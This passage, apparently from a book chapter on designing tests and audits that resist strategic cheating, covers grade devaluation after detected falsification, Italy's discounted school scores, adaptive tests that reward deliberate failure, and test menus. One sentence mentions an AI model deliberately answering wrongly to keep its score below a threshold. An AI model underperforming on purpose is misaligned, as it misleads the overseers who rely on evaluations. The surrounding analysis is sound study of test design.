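An audit can add a fixed cost to every lie if the chance of detection doesn't depend on the size of the lie. Suppose agents who falsify face a 5% chance of a penalty worth five approvals, which adds 0.25 to the cost of every lie in the logarithmic example. The growth interval shrinks to between −0.64 and 0.64, and the chance of approval jumps from 37.5% just below the baseline to 62.5% just above it. The receiver's loss from requiring honesty falls from 0.025 to 0.008 per agent, not counting the cost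 of the audits.

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) studies a lender who chooses a scoring rule and an audit policy together. In its example, a rejected applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6, inflate his income for 0.3 or overstate his assets for 0.2, and he loses 2 if the lender catches him cheating. With a 5% chance of detection, overstating assets has an expected cost of 0.3, so he cheats. With a 40% chance, the expected cost rises to 1.0, so he earns the credential. Checking 20% of asset claims and 15% of income claims would be just enough to make cheating no better than earning the credential.

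Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that total welfare is highest when audits are just enough to deter cheating. More checking wastes money and wrongly accuses more honest people. Applicants respond the same way to a 20% chance of losing 2 as to a 2% chance of losing 20. A lender who doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers rare checks with severe penalties, while a planner who counts that harm prefers frequent checks with mild ones.

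## Choosing the grades when falsification can be detected

An audit that catches cheating can lead to a fine, but it also gives the receiver information. If she learns that a school disguised ten weak candidates as strong ones, its top grade becomes weaker evidence that a candidate is strong. If that evidence becomes weak enough, she stops approving candidates with the grade, including those who earned it. A designer can therefore choose the grades so that an agent who cheats loses approvals he would have had by staying honest.

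Perez-Richet and Skreta study the extreme case of this threat, where the receiver learns the agent's whole policy before she decides. In practice, she might learn it from software logs, factory records or, for an AI system, the developer's data.

### Why a pass-or-fail test wastes the information

Suppose a school submits 100 candidates, 30 good and 70 bad. Approving a good one is worth +2 to the receiver and approving a bad one −2. The school can make bad candidates look good at no cost, but cannot make good ones look bad. If the receiver knew who was good, she would gain 60 in total, or 0.60 per candidate. With no test, she rejects everyone and gets 0.

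If the test passes good inputs and fails bad ones, the school disguises 30 of the bad candidates, as in the earlier persuasion example. Half of those who pass are then good, and the receiver gains nothing by approving them.

Changing the odds of passing doesn't help the receiver. In any useful pass-or-fail test, a good input passes more often than a bad one, so the school gets more passes each time it disguises a bad input as good. The receiver approves inputs that pass as long as their average value is at least zero, so the school keeps falsifying until the average falls to zero. When falsification is free, every two-grade test is therefore worth 0 to the receiver, even though she sees exactly how much the school cheated.

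### A middle grade that is only just worth approving

With a third grade, the school can lose many approvals by disguising even one bad candidate. The designer gives good inputs the middle grade with probability 1/3 and the top grade otherwise. Bad inputs get the middle grade with probability 1/7 and fail otherwise. If the school is honest, 10 good and 10 bad candidates get the middle grade, so their average value is zero and the receiver is just willing to approve them. Any disguise adds bad candidates to this group and pushes its average below zero, so the receiver rejects the whole group.

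| Bad candidates disguised | Top grade (good / bad) | Middle grade (good / bad) | Candidates approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 / 0 | 10 / 10 | 40 |
| 3 | 20 / 2 | 10 / 10.6 | 22 |
| 15 | 20 / 10 | 10 / 12.9 | 30 |
| 30 | 20 / 20 | 10 / 15.7 | 40 |
| 36 | 20 / 24 | 10 / 16.9 | 0 |

If the school cheats, its best policy is to disguise 30 candidates. This gets it 40 approvals, the same number as it gets by being honest, so it has no reason to cheat. The receiver approves all 30 good candidates and 10 bad ones, for a gain of 0.40 per candidate.

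A probability of 1/3 is the lowest that deters the school from disguising candidates. If only a quarter of good inputs got the middle grade, the school would get 37.5 approvals by being honest and 45 by disguising 30 candidates. A higher probability would deter the school more strongly but let in more bad candidates alongside the good ones. At one half, the receiver's gain falls to 0.30.

### Adding more grades

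The three-grade test deters some policies more than it needs to, which leaves slack the designer can use. A school that disguises three candidates loses nearly half its approvals, when losing one would have been enough to deter it.

To deter the school from disguising 30 candidates, she has to keep enough good candidates out of the top grade, the only grade that would survive that much falsification. A middle grade worth zero includes one bad candidate for each good one, and a slightly better middle grade would include fewer. The better grade would survive a little falsification, so it would deter small amounts less, but the test was deterring those more than necessary. Adding a well-placed fourth grade raises the receiver's gain from 0.40 to 0.42.

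Continuing in this way leads to the optimal test, which Perez-Richet and Skreta derive for any two states. It has a single failing grade and a continuum of passing grades. If each grade is labelled with the average state of the candidates who get it when the agent is honest, the passing grades in the example run from 0 to 2. Good candidates never fail. About 62% of them get the top grade, and the rest get grades spread from 0 upwards, concentrated near 0. About 90% of bad candidates fail, and the rest get the lower passing grades, which some good candidates also get. The receiver gains 0.46.

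As the school cheats more, the receiver stops approving more of the grades, starting with the lowest. If the school disguises 7 candidates, she stops approving grades below 0.16. If it disguises 21, she stops approving grades below 0.8, and if it disguises 30, she approves only the top grade. The test places just enough candidates at each grade to make these losses cancel the school's gains, so the school expects about 37 approvals at every level of falsification from 0 to 30. If any of these levels were strictly worse for the school than honesty, the designer could still improve the test.

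Perez-Richet and Skreta also prove that the optimal test always gives the receiver at least half of what she would gain from knowing every state, even if falsification is free. The three-grade test is enough to show this. Its value is the full-information value multiplied by the chance that a good candidate gets the top grade. If accepting a good candidate gains the receiver *g* and accepting a bad one loses her *b*, a good candidate's chance of getting the middle grade must be *g*/(*b* + 2*g*), which is always less than one half.

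No better guarantee is possible. The optimal test comes close to the bound when good candidates are rare and very valuable. If 1% are good and the gain from each is 98 times the loss from a bad one, the optimal test delivers 51% of the full-information value. In the main example it delivers 76%.

Most of the benefit comes from the third grade. In a numerical analysis, Perez-Richet and Skreta find that the best three-grade test always achieves at least 80% of the value of the optimal test. In the example it achieves 87%, so an agency that finds a long scale impractical loses fairly little by using three grades.

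### Who gains from detection

The next table compares the best tests with and without detection in the same example, except that disguising a candidate is no longer free. All amounts are per candidate, and approval is worth 1 to the school.

| Cost of disguising one candidate | Receiver, no detection | School, no detection | Receiver, three grades with detection | Receiver, best test with detection | School, best test with detection |
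|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Detection benefits the school as well as the receiver. When falsification is hidden and easy, the designer has to reject many good candidates to deter it, so the school should welcome inspectors. Perez-Richet and Skreta point out that making falsification visible is equivalent to letting the agent commit to how much he falsifies.

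Without detection, a higher cost of cheating helps the school in this example because it allows more good candidates to pass. With detection, the designer responds to a higher cost by passing fewer bad candidates, and the school's payoff falls steadily.

### Why honesty costs nothing with two states

The optimal test in the example gives the school no reason to falsify, and with two states the designer loses no accuracy by requiring this. Suppose some other test leads the school to disguise a fifth of its bad candidates as good. The designer can change that test to treat a random fifth of bad inputs as good. If the school is now honest, every candidate gets the same grades as before, and the school saves the cost of the disguises.

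The school would gain from adding disguises of its own under the new test only if it would also have gained from adding them under the old one. It could have reached any result of falsifying under the new test by combining the old and new disguises under the old test. With two states, the combined policy never costs more than its two parts separately, because a candidate needs disguising only once.

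This is the falsification-proofness principle. Perez-Richet and Skreta prove it for two states, whether or not the receiver sees the falsification, and for any number of states if falsification is free.

With three states and costly lies, a designer can't always replace a test that agents cheat on with one that passes the same agents honestly. Kephart's example of the dyed produce showed this, and it remains true when the receiver can detect falsification. In an example by Perez-Richet and Skreta with states of −3, 1 and 3, a test that passes only a 3 gives the receiver a perfect result. If the designer instead passes 1s directly to spare them the cost of faking, the agent disguises two thirds of the −3s as 1s, and the receiver gets nothing even though she sees the falsification.

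### More than two states

With many states, a designer can combine devaluation with a high operational standard. Perez-Richet and Skreta construct a three-grade test that does this, though they don't claim that it is the best possible. Take the population from the pass-mark section, with states spread evenly from −3 to 2, and suppose first that falsification is free. The test treats inputs as follows:

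- An input of 2, the highest state, gets the middle grade with probability 1/3 and the top grade otherwise.
- A compliant input below 2 gets the middle grade with probability 1/3 and fails otherwise.
- A noncompliant input above about −2 gets the middle grade slightly less than a third of the time and fails otherwise.
- Any lower input fails.

The agent is a single producer, such as a carmaker, who decides for all the units. He fakes a 2 for every compliant unit, because that guarantees approval. This is productive falsification, and it doesn't change the middle grade's average value, which the designer has set at zero. If he also fakes a 2 for noncompliant units, they get the middle grade slightly more often. That makes the grade's average value negative, so the receiver rejects units with that grade. He therefore doesn't falsify the results of noncompliant units, and about a third of those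 above −2 are approved.

The receiver gains 0.27 per unit. She would gain 0.40 if she knew every state, and nothing under any test if falsification were hidden. Detection helps her less as the cost of falsification rises. With the earlier cost function, it raises her gain from 0.15 to 0.32 if γ is 0.5, and from 0.31 to 0.37 if γ is 1. Once γ reaches 1.5, detection adds nothing because a high pass mark already gives her the full 0.40.

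Under this test, a report of widespread falsification would be no cause for alarm, because the producer is supposed to falsify the results of every compliant unit below the top. The receiver has to know which kinds of unit the producer disguised, as well as how many.

### When detection misses or makes mistakes

Perez-Richet and Skreta assume perfect detection and only conjecture that devaluation would still work without it. We can check this in the two-state example with free falsification. Suppose the receiver discovers the school's policy with some probability and otherwise takes the grades at face value. The designer then has to put more good candidates in the middle grade to deter the school from falsifying. The best three-grade test of this kind is worth 0.38 if the chance of discovery is 90%, 0.33 if it is 70% and 0.20 if it is 50%. At 40% it is worth nothing, because the school would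 do better to disguise all 70 bad candidates and risk discovery.

Detection can also work candidate by candidate. *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion* (2026) studies a receiver whose fact-checking has some probability of replacing a false report with the truth, an approach it traces to Ederer and Min (2022). Such a check corrects only the false reports it catches, whereas devaluation changes what a grade is worth for everyone who holds it.

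False accusations cause a different problem. A receiver who understands the three-grade test expects the school to be honest, so if she knows that the detector sometimes accuses honest schools, she will attribute any accusation to error and approve the middle grade anyway. The school can foresee this and cheat. The agency can avoid the problem by fixing the discount in advance and applying it itself, so that the receiver sees only the discounted grade. If the detector wrongly accuses 10% of honest schools, the designer has to raise the share of good candidates in the middle grade from 33% to 36%, and the receiver still gains 0.39. Most of the harm falls on good candidates from the accused schools.

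Some schools may also be able to make good candidates look bad. If that is free, the school can reverse the meaning of the grades by submitting its 30 good candidates as bad and 40 of its bad ones as good. Half of the candidates who fail are then good, so the receiver approves candidates with the failing grade, and the school gets 51 approvals instead of 40. In the three-grade example, this stops being worthwhile once making a good candidate look bad costs at least 0.38. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that their optimal test also withstands this kind of falsification if it is costly enough.

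### When the receiver reacts too weakly

The deterrent depends on the receiver rejecting a grade that has become only slightly bad. When the school disguises 15 candidates, the average value of the middle grade falls from 0 to −0.25. If the receiver overlooks changes up to that size, the school disguises 15 candidates and gets 53 approvals, and her gain drops from 0.40 to 0.14. If she ignores the reports altogether and trusts every pass, the school disguises everybody and she loses 0.80 per candidate.

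The designer also needs a good estimate of how many candidates are good. If she designed the test for 30% and the true share is 28%, the middle grade is worth less than zero even when the school is honest. The receiver then rejects it, which removes the threat of devaluation and makes the test worthless. The designer can leave a margin by giving bad inputs the middle grade with probability 1/8 instead of 1/7. The test is then worth 0.35 if 28% are good. But if 30% are good, the school uses up the margin by disguising 6 candidates, and the receiver gets 0.32 instead of 0.40.

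To be deterred, whoever cheats must also bear the devaluation. The school in the example decides for all its candidates, so it takes into account the middle-grade approvals it would lose. If each candidate decided for himself, one more falsified result would hardly affect the grade's average, and every bad candidate would cheat. Reporting falsification for a whole country's exam would therefore do little to deter any one school, but a separate report on each school would deter it.

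### If the receiver could reject every falsifier

None of this would be necessary if the receiver could commit to rejecting the whole school at the first sign of falsification. Perez-Richet and Skreta note that she would then get the full-information result. When falsification is hidden, being able to commit does not help her.

But she would not want to carry out the threat. If the school disguised three candidates under a perfect pass-or-fail test, 30 of the 33 who passed would still be good, and rejecting them all would lower her payoff by 54. Cetemen and Dilmé find a similar weakness in their model of probation, where an employer who cannot bind her later decisions either waits, at a loss, and decides correctly, or decides at once and risks a mistake. Devaluation works without such a promise, because the receiver has no reason to approve a grade whose average value is negative.

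A regulator can have this power if the law voids any certificate obtained by tampering, but she still needs reliable detection. In the example, the school gets only 30 approvals if it is honest under a perfect test, so it would prefer to disguise everyone if the chance of discovery were below 70%. The three-grade test remains useful down to a 40% chance of discovery, because it gives an honest school some extra approvals.

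### Italy's discounted test scores

INVALSI, the institute that runs Italy's national school tests, gives primary schools their average results after deducting the estimated effect of cheating (INVALSI 2025). It also shows each school the percentage of the school's observed score that it attributes to anomalies, which may come from pupils copying, teachers suggesting answers or staff making changes when they enter the data.

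*L'esperienza di restituzione dei dati al netto del cheating* (Falzetti, 2013) describes how the institute began returning discounted scores in 2012. The institute calculated an index from 0 to 1 for each class, which rose when scores were high, pupils' results were unusually similar, and few answers were missing. It left the scores alone if the index was below a low threshold, multiplied them by one minus the index if it was above the threshold, and withheld them if it exceeded 0.5. In the second-grade Italian test, it discounted the scores of 53% of classes and withheld those of another 7%.

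This rule is cruder than the devaluation in the theory. *Monitoring and Sanctioning Cheating at School* (Lucifora and Tonello, 2019) interprets the index as the probability that cheating occurred. Suppose a class scores 70% and has an index of 0.3, and cheating would have added 10 points. The best estimate of its honest score is then 67%, but the rule reports 49%. Schools complained that the institute had penalised their best classes, and Falzetti acknowledged that the method could flag a school for practising the tests and telling pupils to answer every question.

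Lucifora and Tonello found that schools whose scores the institute had discounted or withheld did not cheat significantly less in the sixth and tenth grades the following year. To separate the effect of the sanction from schools' existing habits of cheating, they used the random assignment of inspectors the year before, which had reduced cheating, and therefore sanctions, in some schools. The presence of inspectors had a clearer effect, cutting the index by about 20%, but it also raised absences by about 8%, possibly because schools kept weaker pupils away.

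This is weak evidence against devaluation as a deterrent. By the second year every school knew about the discounts, so comparing schools with and without past sanctions cannot reveal an effect shared by all of them. The stakes were also low, and schools learned the results months later. Lucifora and Tonello suggest that the delay and the noisy index weakened the threat. Sanctioned schools did reduce absences, which are easy to observe immediately.

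IZA World of Labor's *How manipulating test scores affects school accountability and student achievement* points out that any correction of scores also rests on assumptions, because nobody can observe what the manipulated scores would otherwise have been. Dropping suspicious scores doesn't solve this, because teachers are probably more likely to alter weak pupils' papers. The paper recommends controlled retests, independent marking or randomly assigned monitors, all of which would also give an agency better data for its discounts.

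### What a testing agency would publish

Before the test, the agency would publish the grades, the odds of each grade for each kind of input, and the rule for discounting the grades, because the agent has to know in advance what he would lose by cheating.

Perez-Richet and Skreta suggest that, along with the results, the agency could report either how much falsification it detected or what each grade is worth after discounting for it. The second option is easier for the receiver, who doesn't have to calculate the discount. For a school that disguised 15 candidates in the three-grade example, the agency would report that the top grade had fallen in value from 2 to 0.67 and the middle grade from 0 to −0.25. The receiver would then know to approve candidates with the top grade and reject those with the middle grade.

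The agency would have to keep the grades separate, because merging the top and middle grades into a single "pass" would recreate the worthless test. It would also have to withhold the individual scores, as with a random test. A receiver who saw the scores would approve only the good candidates in the middle grade, and the school would lose its reward for honesty.

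## Choosing the tasks and their order

Exams, job interviews and probation periods consist of many tasks, and the designer can choose each one in light of earlier results. *TestAgent* (2025) describes the usual procedure for this, called adaptive testing, in which the examiner updates an estimate of the candidate's ability after every answer and picks the next question to suit that estimate. The purpose is to measure ability with as few questions as possible. *SecProbe* (2026), a test of AI coding agents on security vulnerabilities, started with 150 tasks and added new ones where it had measured the agents' ability least well. It reached its target precision after 94 new tasks, compared with 178 when the new tasks were random.

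If later tasks depend on earlier answers, a candidate can influence which tasks he gets. He may fail an early task on purpose to make the rest of the test easier. Deb and Stewart (2018), in *Optimal adaptive testing*, mention an interviewee who pretends not to know an answer because he is more afraid of the follow-up questions than of missing this one.

### How a test can reward failure

In one of their examples, the designer wants to pass only good candidates. She can set three tasks, each either easy or hard. The table shows how often each kind of candidate succeeds if he tries.

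| Candidate | Share of candidates | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 40% | 100% | 90% |
| Mediocre | 10% | 85% | 80% |
| Weak | 50% | 80% | 0% |

If every candidate always tried to succeed, the best test would start with a hard task, which no weak candidate can do. Anyone who succeeds must then complete two easy tasks to pass, because good candidates never fail easy tasks. Anyone who fails gets a second hard task. If he succeeds at that one, he must complete an easy task to pass. If he fails again, he must complete a third hard task.

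A mediocre candidate who succeeds at the first task has a 0.85 × 0.85 = 72% chance of passing. If he fails it, his chance is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 84%. He therefore fails on purpose, which raises his overall chance from 75% to 84%.

The designer can fix this by changing the order of the tasks. The best test without randomness starts with an easy task and rejects anyone who fails it. The rest get a hard task. Those who succeed at it then get an easy task, and those who fail get another hard one. Everyone who succeeds at this last task passes the test. Nobody gains by failing a task on purpose. Suppose the designer gains 1 point for each good candidate who passes and loses 1 point for each other candidate who passes. Per 100 candidates, the first test gives her 32.5 points when everybody tries, but only 31.6 when mediocre candidates fail on purpose. The reordered test gives her almost 32.5.

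### When the most informative task is best

Deb and Stewart's general model has any number of tasks and types of candidate. The designer, who is also the receiver, announces in advance which task will follow each sequence of results and which sequences will pass. The candidate knows his ability and decides how hard to try at each task. Effort is no burden to him and the designer can't see it, so he has no reason to hold back unless failing a task would help him. In effect, he can make his ability look lower than it is, but not higher.

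Deb and Stewart compare the designer's best test with a full-effort benchmark, which is the test that would be best if everyone always tried. The designer can find the benchmark by working backwards from the last task. If one task is more informative than all the others, the benchmark uses it every time, because the designer could reproduce the results of any other task by adding noise to the results of this one.

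This argument can break down when candidates choose their effort, since the added noise may change who gains by trying. Deb and Stewart prove that if one task is the most informative, the designer should still set it every time, provided that every good type is at least as likely as every bad type to succeed at each task. They call this condition group monotonicity. Under this test, all candidates try their best, and they pass if they succeed often enough, regardless of the order of their successes and failures.

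Every candidate tries because the next task is the same whatever happens, so failing only means one fewer success. The harder part of the proof shows that no other test does better. It takes any test that sometimes uses a different task and replaces that task with the most informative one, followed by a random draw that decides how the test continues. Candidates may respond by changing their effort, but group monotonicity ensures that this never hurts the designer. She doesn't need to commit to the test, because at the end she wants to pass exactly those candidates whose results make them more likely to be good than bad.

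For this theorem, a more informative task only has to be better at separating good types from bad ones. Under group monotonicity, the designer can check this by computing two ratios for every pair of a good and a bad type: the good type's success rate divided by the bad type's, and the bad type's failure rate divided by the good type's. Both ratios must be at least as high for the more informative task in every pair.

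Which task is more informative can depend on which types the tester wants to pass. Suppose three types succeed at task X 90%, 80% and 20% of the time, and at task Y 40%, 20% and 10% of the time. If she wants to pass the first two types, X is more informative. If she wants to pass only the first, neither task is more informative than the other, because the first type succeeds twice as often as the second at Y but only 1.125 times as often at X. A firm that uses X to screen recruits may therefore also need Y to choose whom to promote.

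In the example with mediocre candidates, group monotonicity holds but no task is the most informative. The easy task is better at distinguishing good candidates from mediocre ones, while the hard task is better at identifying weak ones. Candidates may then fail deliberately. This requires at least three types, because with one good type and one bad type, group monotonicity is enough to make everyone try in the full-effort test.

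The theorem also assumes that everyone wants to pass, so it doesn't cover an AI model that deliberately answers wrongly to keep its score below a threshold. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) gives an example of this.

### When bad candidates can beat good ones

Without group monotonicity, the most informative task can be the wrong choice even in a test with only one task. Another of Deb and Stewart's examples can be set in a laboratory with 1,000 applicants. The laboratory wants the 300 good theorists and 200 good experimenters, but not the 500 generalists. The theorists succeed at task A 50% of the time, the experimenters 20% and the generalists 40%. At task B, the success rates are 35%, 50% and 40%.

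Task A is more informative than task B, because the laboratory could reproduce the results of B by recording a success for 10% of those who succeed at A and 60% of those who fail it. But the laboratory can't use the extra information, as the table shows.

| Rule | Good applicants who pass | Bad applicants who pass | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass those who fail A, if everyone tries | 310 | 300 | +10 |
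| Pass those who fail A, if applicants choose their effort | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Pass those who succeed at A | 190 | 200 | −10 |
| Pass those who succeed at B | 205 | 200 | +5 |

Failing task A is a slightly good sign, because the experimenters are so bad at it. But anyone can fail on purpose, so a rule that rewards failure would admit everyone. The laboratory therefore has to reward success, and only success at task B is a good sign.

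Deb and Stewart also prove a partial converse of their theorem. Whenever some bad type is better than some good type at a task, there is a population and a second, less informative task for which the designer should not use the first task every time. The converse is partial because the most informative task may still be best in other cases. They conclude that a manager can rely on the most informative task where good workers are better at everything, but must consider strategic behaviour where workers specialise.

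### When deliberate failure helps the designer

Deliberate failure can also be useful. Suppose that 1,000 candidates include 60 stars, 440 solid candidates and 500 bad ones, and the designer wants to pass the stars and the solid candidates. Stars succeed 100% of the time at an easy task and 50% of the time at a hard one. Solid candidates succeed 50% of the time at both. Bad candidates succeed 50% of the time at the easy task and 40% of the time at the hard one.

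The full-effort test has three hard tasks and passes anyone who succeeds at two or more, so nobody gains by failing a task. It passes 250 good candidates and 176 bad ones, for a net gain of 74.

Deb and Stewart describe a stranger test that does better. It starts with an easy task, and there are two ways to pass:

- succeed at three easy tasks in a row;
- fail the easy task, fail a hard one, and then succeed at another hard one.

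Stars succeed at all three easy tasks. The other candidates would do so only one time in eight, so they fail the first two on purpose and try only at the last. Half the solid candidates and 40% of the bad ones pass. The designer passes 280 good candidates and 200 bad ones, for a net gain of 80. The deliberate failures help her, since her gain would be only 47.5 if everyone tried at every task.

A designer who can't commit to her rule may be unable to use such a test. Suppose stars succeed at an easy task 99.9% of the time. A candidate who succeeds twice and then fails must be a star, because everyone else failed the first task on purpose. The designer would want to pass him despite the rule. Solid and bad candidates would foresee this and try at the easy tasks, so the test would stop working.

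### Letting candidates choose their test

In that test, the first two tasks mainly let candidates show how they want to be tested, and the designer could ask them instead. She could let them choose between three easy tasks, where they must succeed at all three, and three hard tasks, where they must succeed at two. Stars choose the easy tasks and always pass. The others choose the hard ones, and half the solid candidates and 35% of the bad ones pass. Her net gain rises from 80 to 104 because nobody wastes two tasks on deliberate failures.

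A menu of tests can help even when all the candidates take the same tasks. Suppose there is a written task and a practical one. Good writers always succeed at the written task, good practitioners always succeed at the practical one, and the chance of success is 50% in every other case. If success at either task is enough to pass, all the good candidates and 75% of the bad ones pass. If each candidate has to say in advance which task should count, all the good ones still pass, but only 50% of the bad ones do.

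Deb and Stewart show that a menu of tests never needs to include more tests than there are good types. When their main theorem applies, a menu does no better than the single best test.

*Designing the Optimal Menu of Tests* (Hancart, 2022) studies the option some American universities give applicants to apply without taking a standardised test such as the SAT. Suppose that of 100 applicants, 40 are good students who always get a high grade, and 15 are good students who get one only half the time. The other 45 are students the university doesn't want, and they get a high grade two thirds of the time. If everyone takes the test, the university admits those with high grades, who include on average 47.5 good students and 30 unwanted ones, for a net gain of 17.5.

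If the test is optional, the 15 good students with unreliable grades don't take it in the equilibrium Hancart describes, and neither do 15 of the bad students. The university is indifferent between admitting and rejecting applicants without a grade, and it admits two thirds of them. Bad students have the same chance of admission whether or not they take the test, so none of them gains by switching. For the good students who don't take it, the chance rises from one half to two thirds, while the number of bad students admitted stays at 30. The university's net gain rises to 20, even though it has less information about some applicants.

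This works because some unwanted students do better on the test than some of the students the university wants, which violates group monotonicity. Hancart proves that with pass-or-fail tests, the most informative one is enough for every possible mix of applicants only if the wanted types are consecutive when ranked by their chance of passing. One test is also enough when quality has a single dimension and the available tests differ only in difficulty. When two tests measure different skills, a designer who wants everyone who excels at either should always offer both. If she wants people who have both skills, one test may be better, because a candidate given a choice could pick the test that hides his weakness.

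Hancart assumes that candidates can't affect their results once they have chosen a test. He points out that hidden effort would generally change the conclusions, but not when higher grades always improve a candidate's chances, since all candidates would then try.

Drug regulators face a similar choice when they decide which clinical trials to accept. Wittbrodt and Yoder study a regulator who can't pay companies or lower the threshold for approval. They find that offering a menu of trials is always better than using the same trial for everyone, because the regulator learns something about what a company knows from the trial it chooses. But even with the best menu, the regulator still rejects too many good drugs. In *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents*, Shi, Wainwright and Bates (2025) link each test on the menu to a different payoff, so that applicants choose different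 tests depending on what they privately know.

A choice of tests is less useful when the tests belong to competing firms. In a later paper, Hancart finds that firms that have to attract candidates all choose the most accurate and least difficult test available, so they get precise information about the candidates that is irrelevant to the job.

### Testing until a decision

So far, bad candidates could not do better than their ability allowed. In Cetemen and Dilmé's model of probation, they can, if they bear the burden of imitating good workers. The employer also decides how long to go on testing. She can look for evidence that a worker is good, which gets him the job, or for evidence that he is bad, which gets him dismissed. Both kinds of test give a bad worker a reason to imitate, so the employer has a limited budget for testing:

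pass rate × (value of the job − value of probation) + fail rate × (value of probation − value of dismissal) ≤ burden of imitation

The pass rate is how often a good worker produces conclusive evidence in his favour, and the fail rate is how often a bad worker who doesn't imitate gets caught. The values are those of a bad worker.

Suppose the job is worth 1 to the worker, dismissal is worth −1, and imitation lowers his payoff by 1.6 per period. If his prospects on probation are worth −0.44, the employer can use a pass rate of up to 1.11, a fail rate of up to 2.88, or a mixture. If his prospects improve to −0.2, the limit on the pass rate rises to 1.33 and the limit on the fail rate drops to 2, because he now has less to gain by passing and more to lose by failing.

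In equilibrium, the employer therefore looks only for failures when her opinion of the worker is low and only for successes when it is high. Suppose she gains 1 from hiring a good worker, loses 1 from hiring a bad one, and pays 0.25 per period of probation. Suppose also that both sides discount the future at a rate of 1 per period. With these numbers, the equilibrium policy is roughly as follows.

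| Employer's belief that the worker is good | What she does |
|---|---|
| Below 31% | Dismisses him at once |
| 31% to 34% | Tests for failure only |
| 34% to 58% | Tests for success only |
| Above 58% | Hires him at once |

If no evidence appears, her belief drifts towards 34%. There she tests for both at a rate of 0.8 and waits for a result.

The kind of test determines who waits longer. If the employer starts with a 50% belief that the worker is good, she tests for success first, and 48% of good workers get the job before her belief falls to 34%. No bad worker gets a decision in that time. Good workers wait about 1.05 periods on average, and bad workers about 1.8. When she tests for failure, good workers wait longer, because only a bad worker can get an early decision.

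In this example, if imitation costs less than 1 per period, deterring it requires tests so weak that probation isn't worthwhile, and the employer decides at once. If imitation costs between 1 and 1.5, she tests only for success until her belief reaches the point where she mixes the two tests. Testing only for failure becomes worthwhile when imitation costs more than 1.5. If probation costs her 0.5 per period or more, she never tests only for success, because waiting for good news costs too much.

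An employer who can commit could also promise never to dismiss anyone and to hire only those who pass, instead of using the constant test for failure described earlier. Bad workers then stay on probation forever, which is better for them than dismissal, so they have less to gain by passing. This lets her use a constant pass rate of 1.6, whereas without commitment the limit is 1.27 when her belief is 50%. Her gain at that belief rises from about 0.10 to 0.13. She has to keep the promise even when she is almost sure that a worker is bad and would rather stop paying for his probation.

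In the model, the employer must hire after a pass and dismiss after a failure. Cetemen and Dilmé report that if she could reconsider after seeing a result, the same outcome would still hold in some cases, but in others both sides would have to act at random. Their results apply better to a formal probation scheme with binding outcomes than to a manager's informal judgement.

When quality changes over time, the designer must also decide when to test again. In the United States, transplant centres must update the medical scores of the sickest liver patients every seven days, and those of others every one, three or twelve months. *When to Request Evidence?* cites evidence that centres quickly report changes that raise a patient's priority but delay reporting changes that lower it. In its model, the best policy is to ask for new evidence more often after results that favour the agent, because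 he will update an unfavourable result himself if his quality improves but has no reason to replace a favourable one.

### Several tests, together or in sequence

When candidates must meet two criteria, the designer also has to decide whether to test both at once. According to Qiu and Shan, this depends on whether candidates fake their qualities or improve them. If candidates fake them, the designer should give strict tests one after the other in a fixed, known order.

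Suppose a biotech company wants a senior scientist with some management experience, but at least as much experience in science. Faking takes effort equal to the straight-line distance between a candidate's true and fake experience, and getting the job is worth 1 unit of effort. To keep out everyone who is unqualified, the company asks for 1 point more management experience than the true minimum, and for 1.41 points more experience in science than in management. Anyone who misses either true criterion would need more than 1 unit of effort to pass.

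One qualified candidate has exactly the management experience the company asks for, and his lead in science is 0.2 points. If the company reads his CV and interviews him at the same time, he has to claim 1.21 more points in science without changing what he claims about management. This costs him 1.21, so he doesn't apply. If the company first checks management on the CV and then science in an interview, he can submit an honest CV. In the interview, he exaggerates his science by 0.61 points and plays down his management by the same amount, which costs him only 0.86.

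A fixed order thus helps qualified candidates pass tests that are stricter than the true criteria. It doesn't let in unqualified ones, because the test for the criterion they miss is too hard for them to pass, even on its own. If the company chose the order at random and kept it secret, candidates wouldn't know which quality to stress and would again have to satisfy both tests together. When the two criteria don't conflict, a fixed order doesn't help candidates, because they can stress one quality without playing down the other.

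Tailoring is harmful when candidates improve their true qualities. Qiu and Shan give the example of a bank that buys liquid assets to pass a liquidity test, then sells them to improve its leverage ratio for the next test. The bank passes both tests without meeting both requirements at the same time. Testing liquidity and leverage together forces it to meet both at once. American banks report the two ratios together, while European banks report them separately.

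If the regulator can't test both requirements at once, she can toss a coin to decide the order and not tell the bank which test came first. Qiu and Shan show that, when costs grow with straight-line distance, this works as well as simultaneous tests unless the requirements conflict very sharply.

Strict tests exclude some qualified fakers even when given in a fixed order, but a menu of procedures can prevent this. Qiu and Shan construct two fixed-order procedures that admit every qualified candidate and nobody else when candidates can choose between them.

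### Checking whether a test rewards deliberate failure

A designer can check an adaptive test before using it by working backwards through it.

1. List the main types of candidate and estimate how often each succeeds at each task when trying. One way is a trial in which everyone gets the same tasks regardless of results and more successes always count for more, so that nobody gains by failing.
2. Look for any task at which a bad type does better than a good one. If there is none and one task is the most informative, set that task every time and count successes. No further check is needed.
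3. Otherwise, start with the last task in each possible sequence. For each type, write down the chance of passing after a success and after a failure.
4. If a type's chance is higher after a failure, assume that he will fail on purpose and use that chance. If not, assume that he tries, and take the average of the two chances weighted by how often he succeeds.
5. Move back one task and repeat until the start of the test. The result is each type's true chance of passing, which the designer can use to recalculate her gain.
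6. If a bad type gains by failing, try a different order or make the rest of the test no easier after a failure, and check again.
7. If only good types gain by failing, leave the test alone or offer them the easier route openly as part of a menu.

A candidate's deliberate failure can help the designer. In another of Deb and Stewart's examples, a moderately good candidate, whom the designer wants to pass, raises his chance of passing from 25% to 28% by failing the first task on purpose. She can then do slightly better by rejecting candidates who succeed at the first task, fail the second and succeed at the third. The moderately good candidate no longer produces that sequence, so the change hurts only bad candidates.

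## Setting a grading standard when schools grade their own students

So far, the designer and the receiver have wanted the same thing. But a school that grades its own students sets the standard and does the marking, and it wants employers and universities to accept as many of its students as possible. Like the persuading grader with 30 good candidates in 100, the school may prefer grades that reveal less than it knows.

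### The rise in grades

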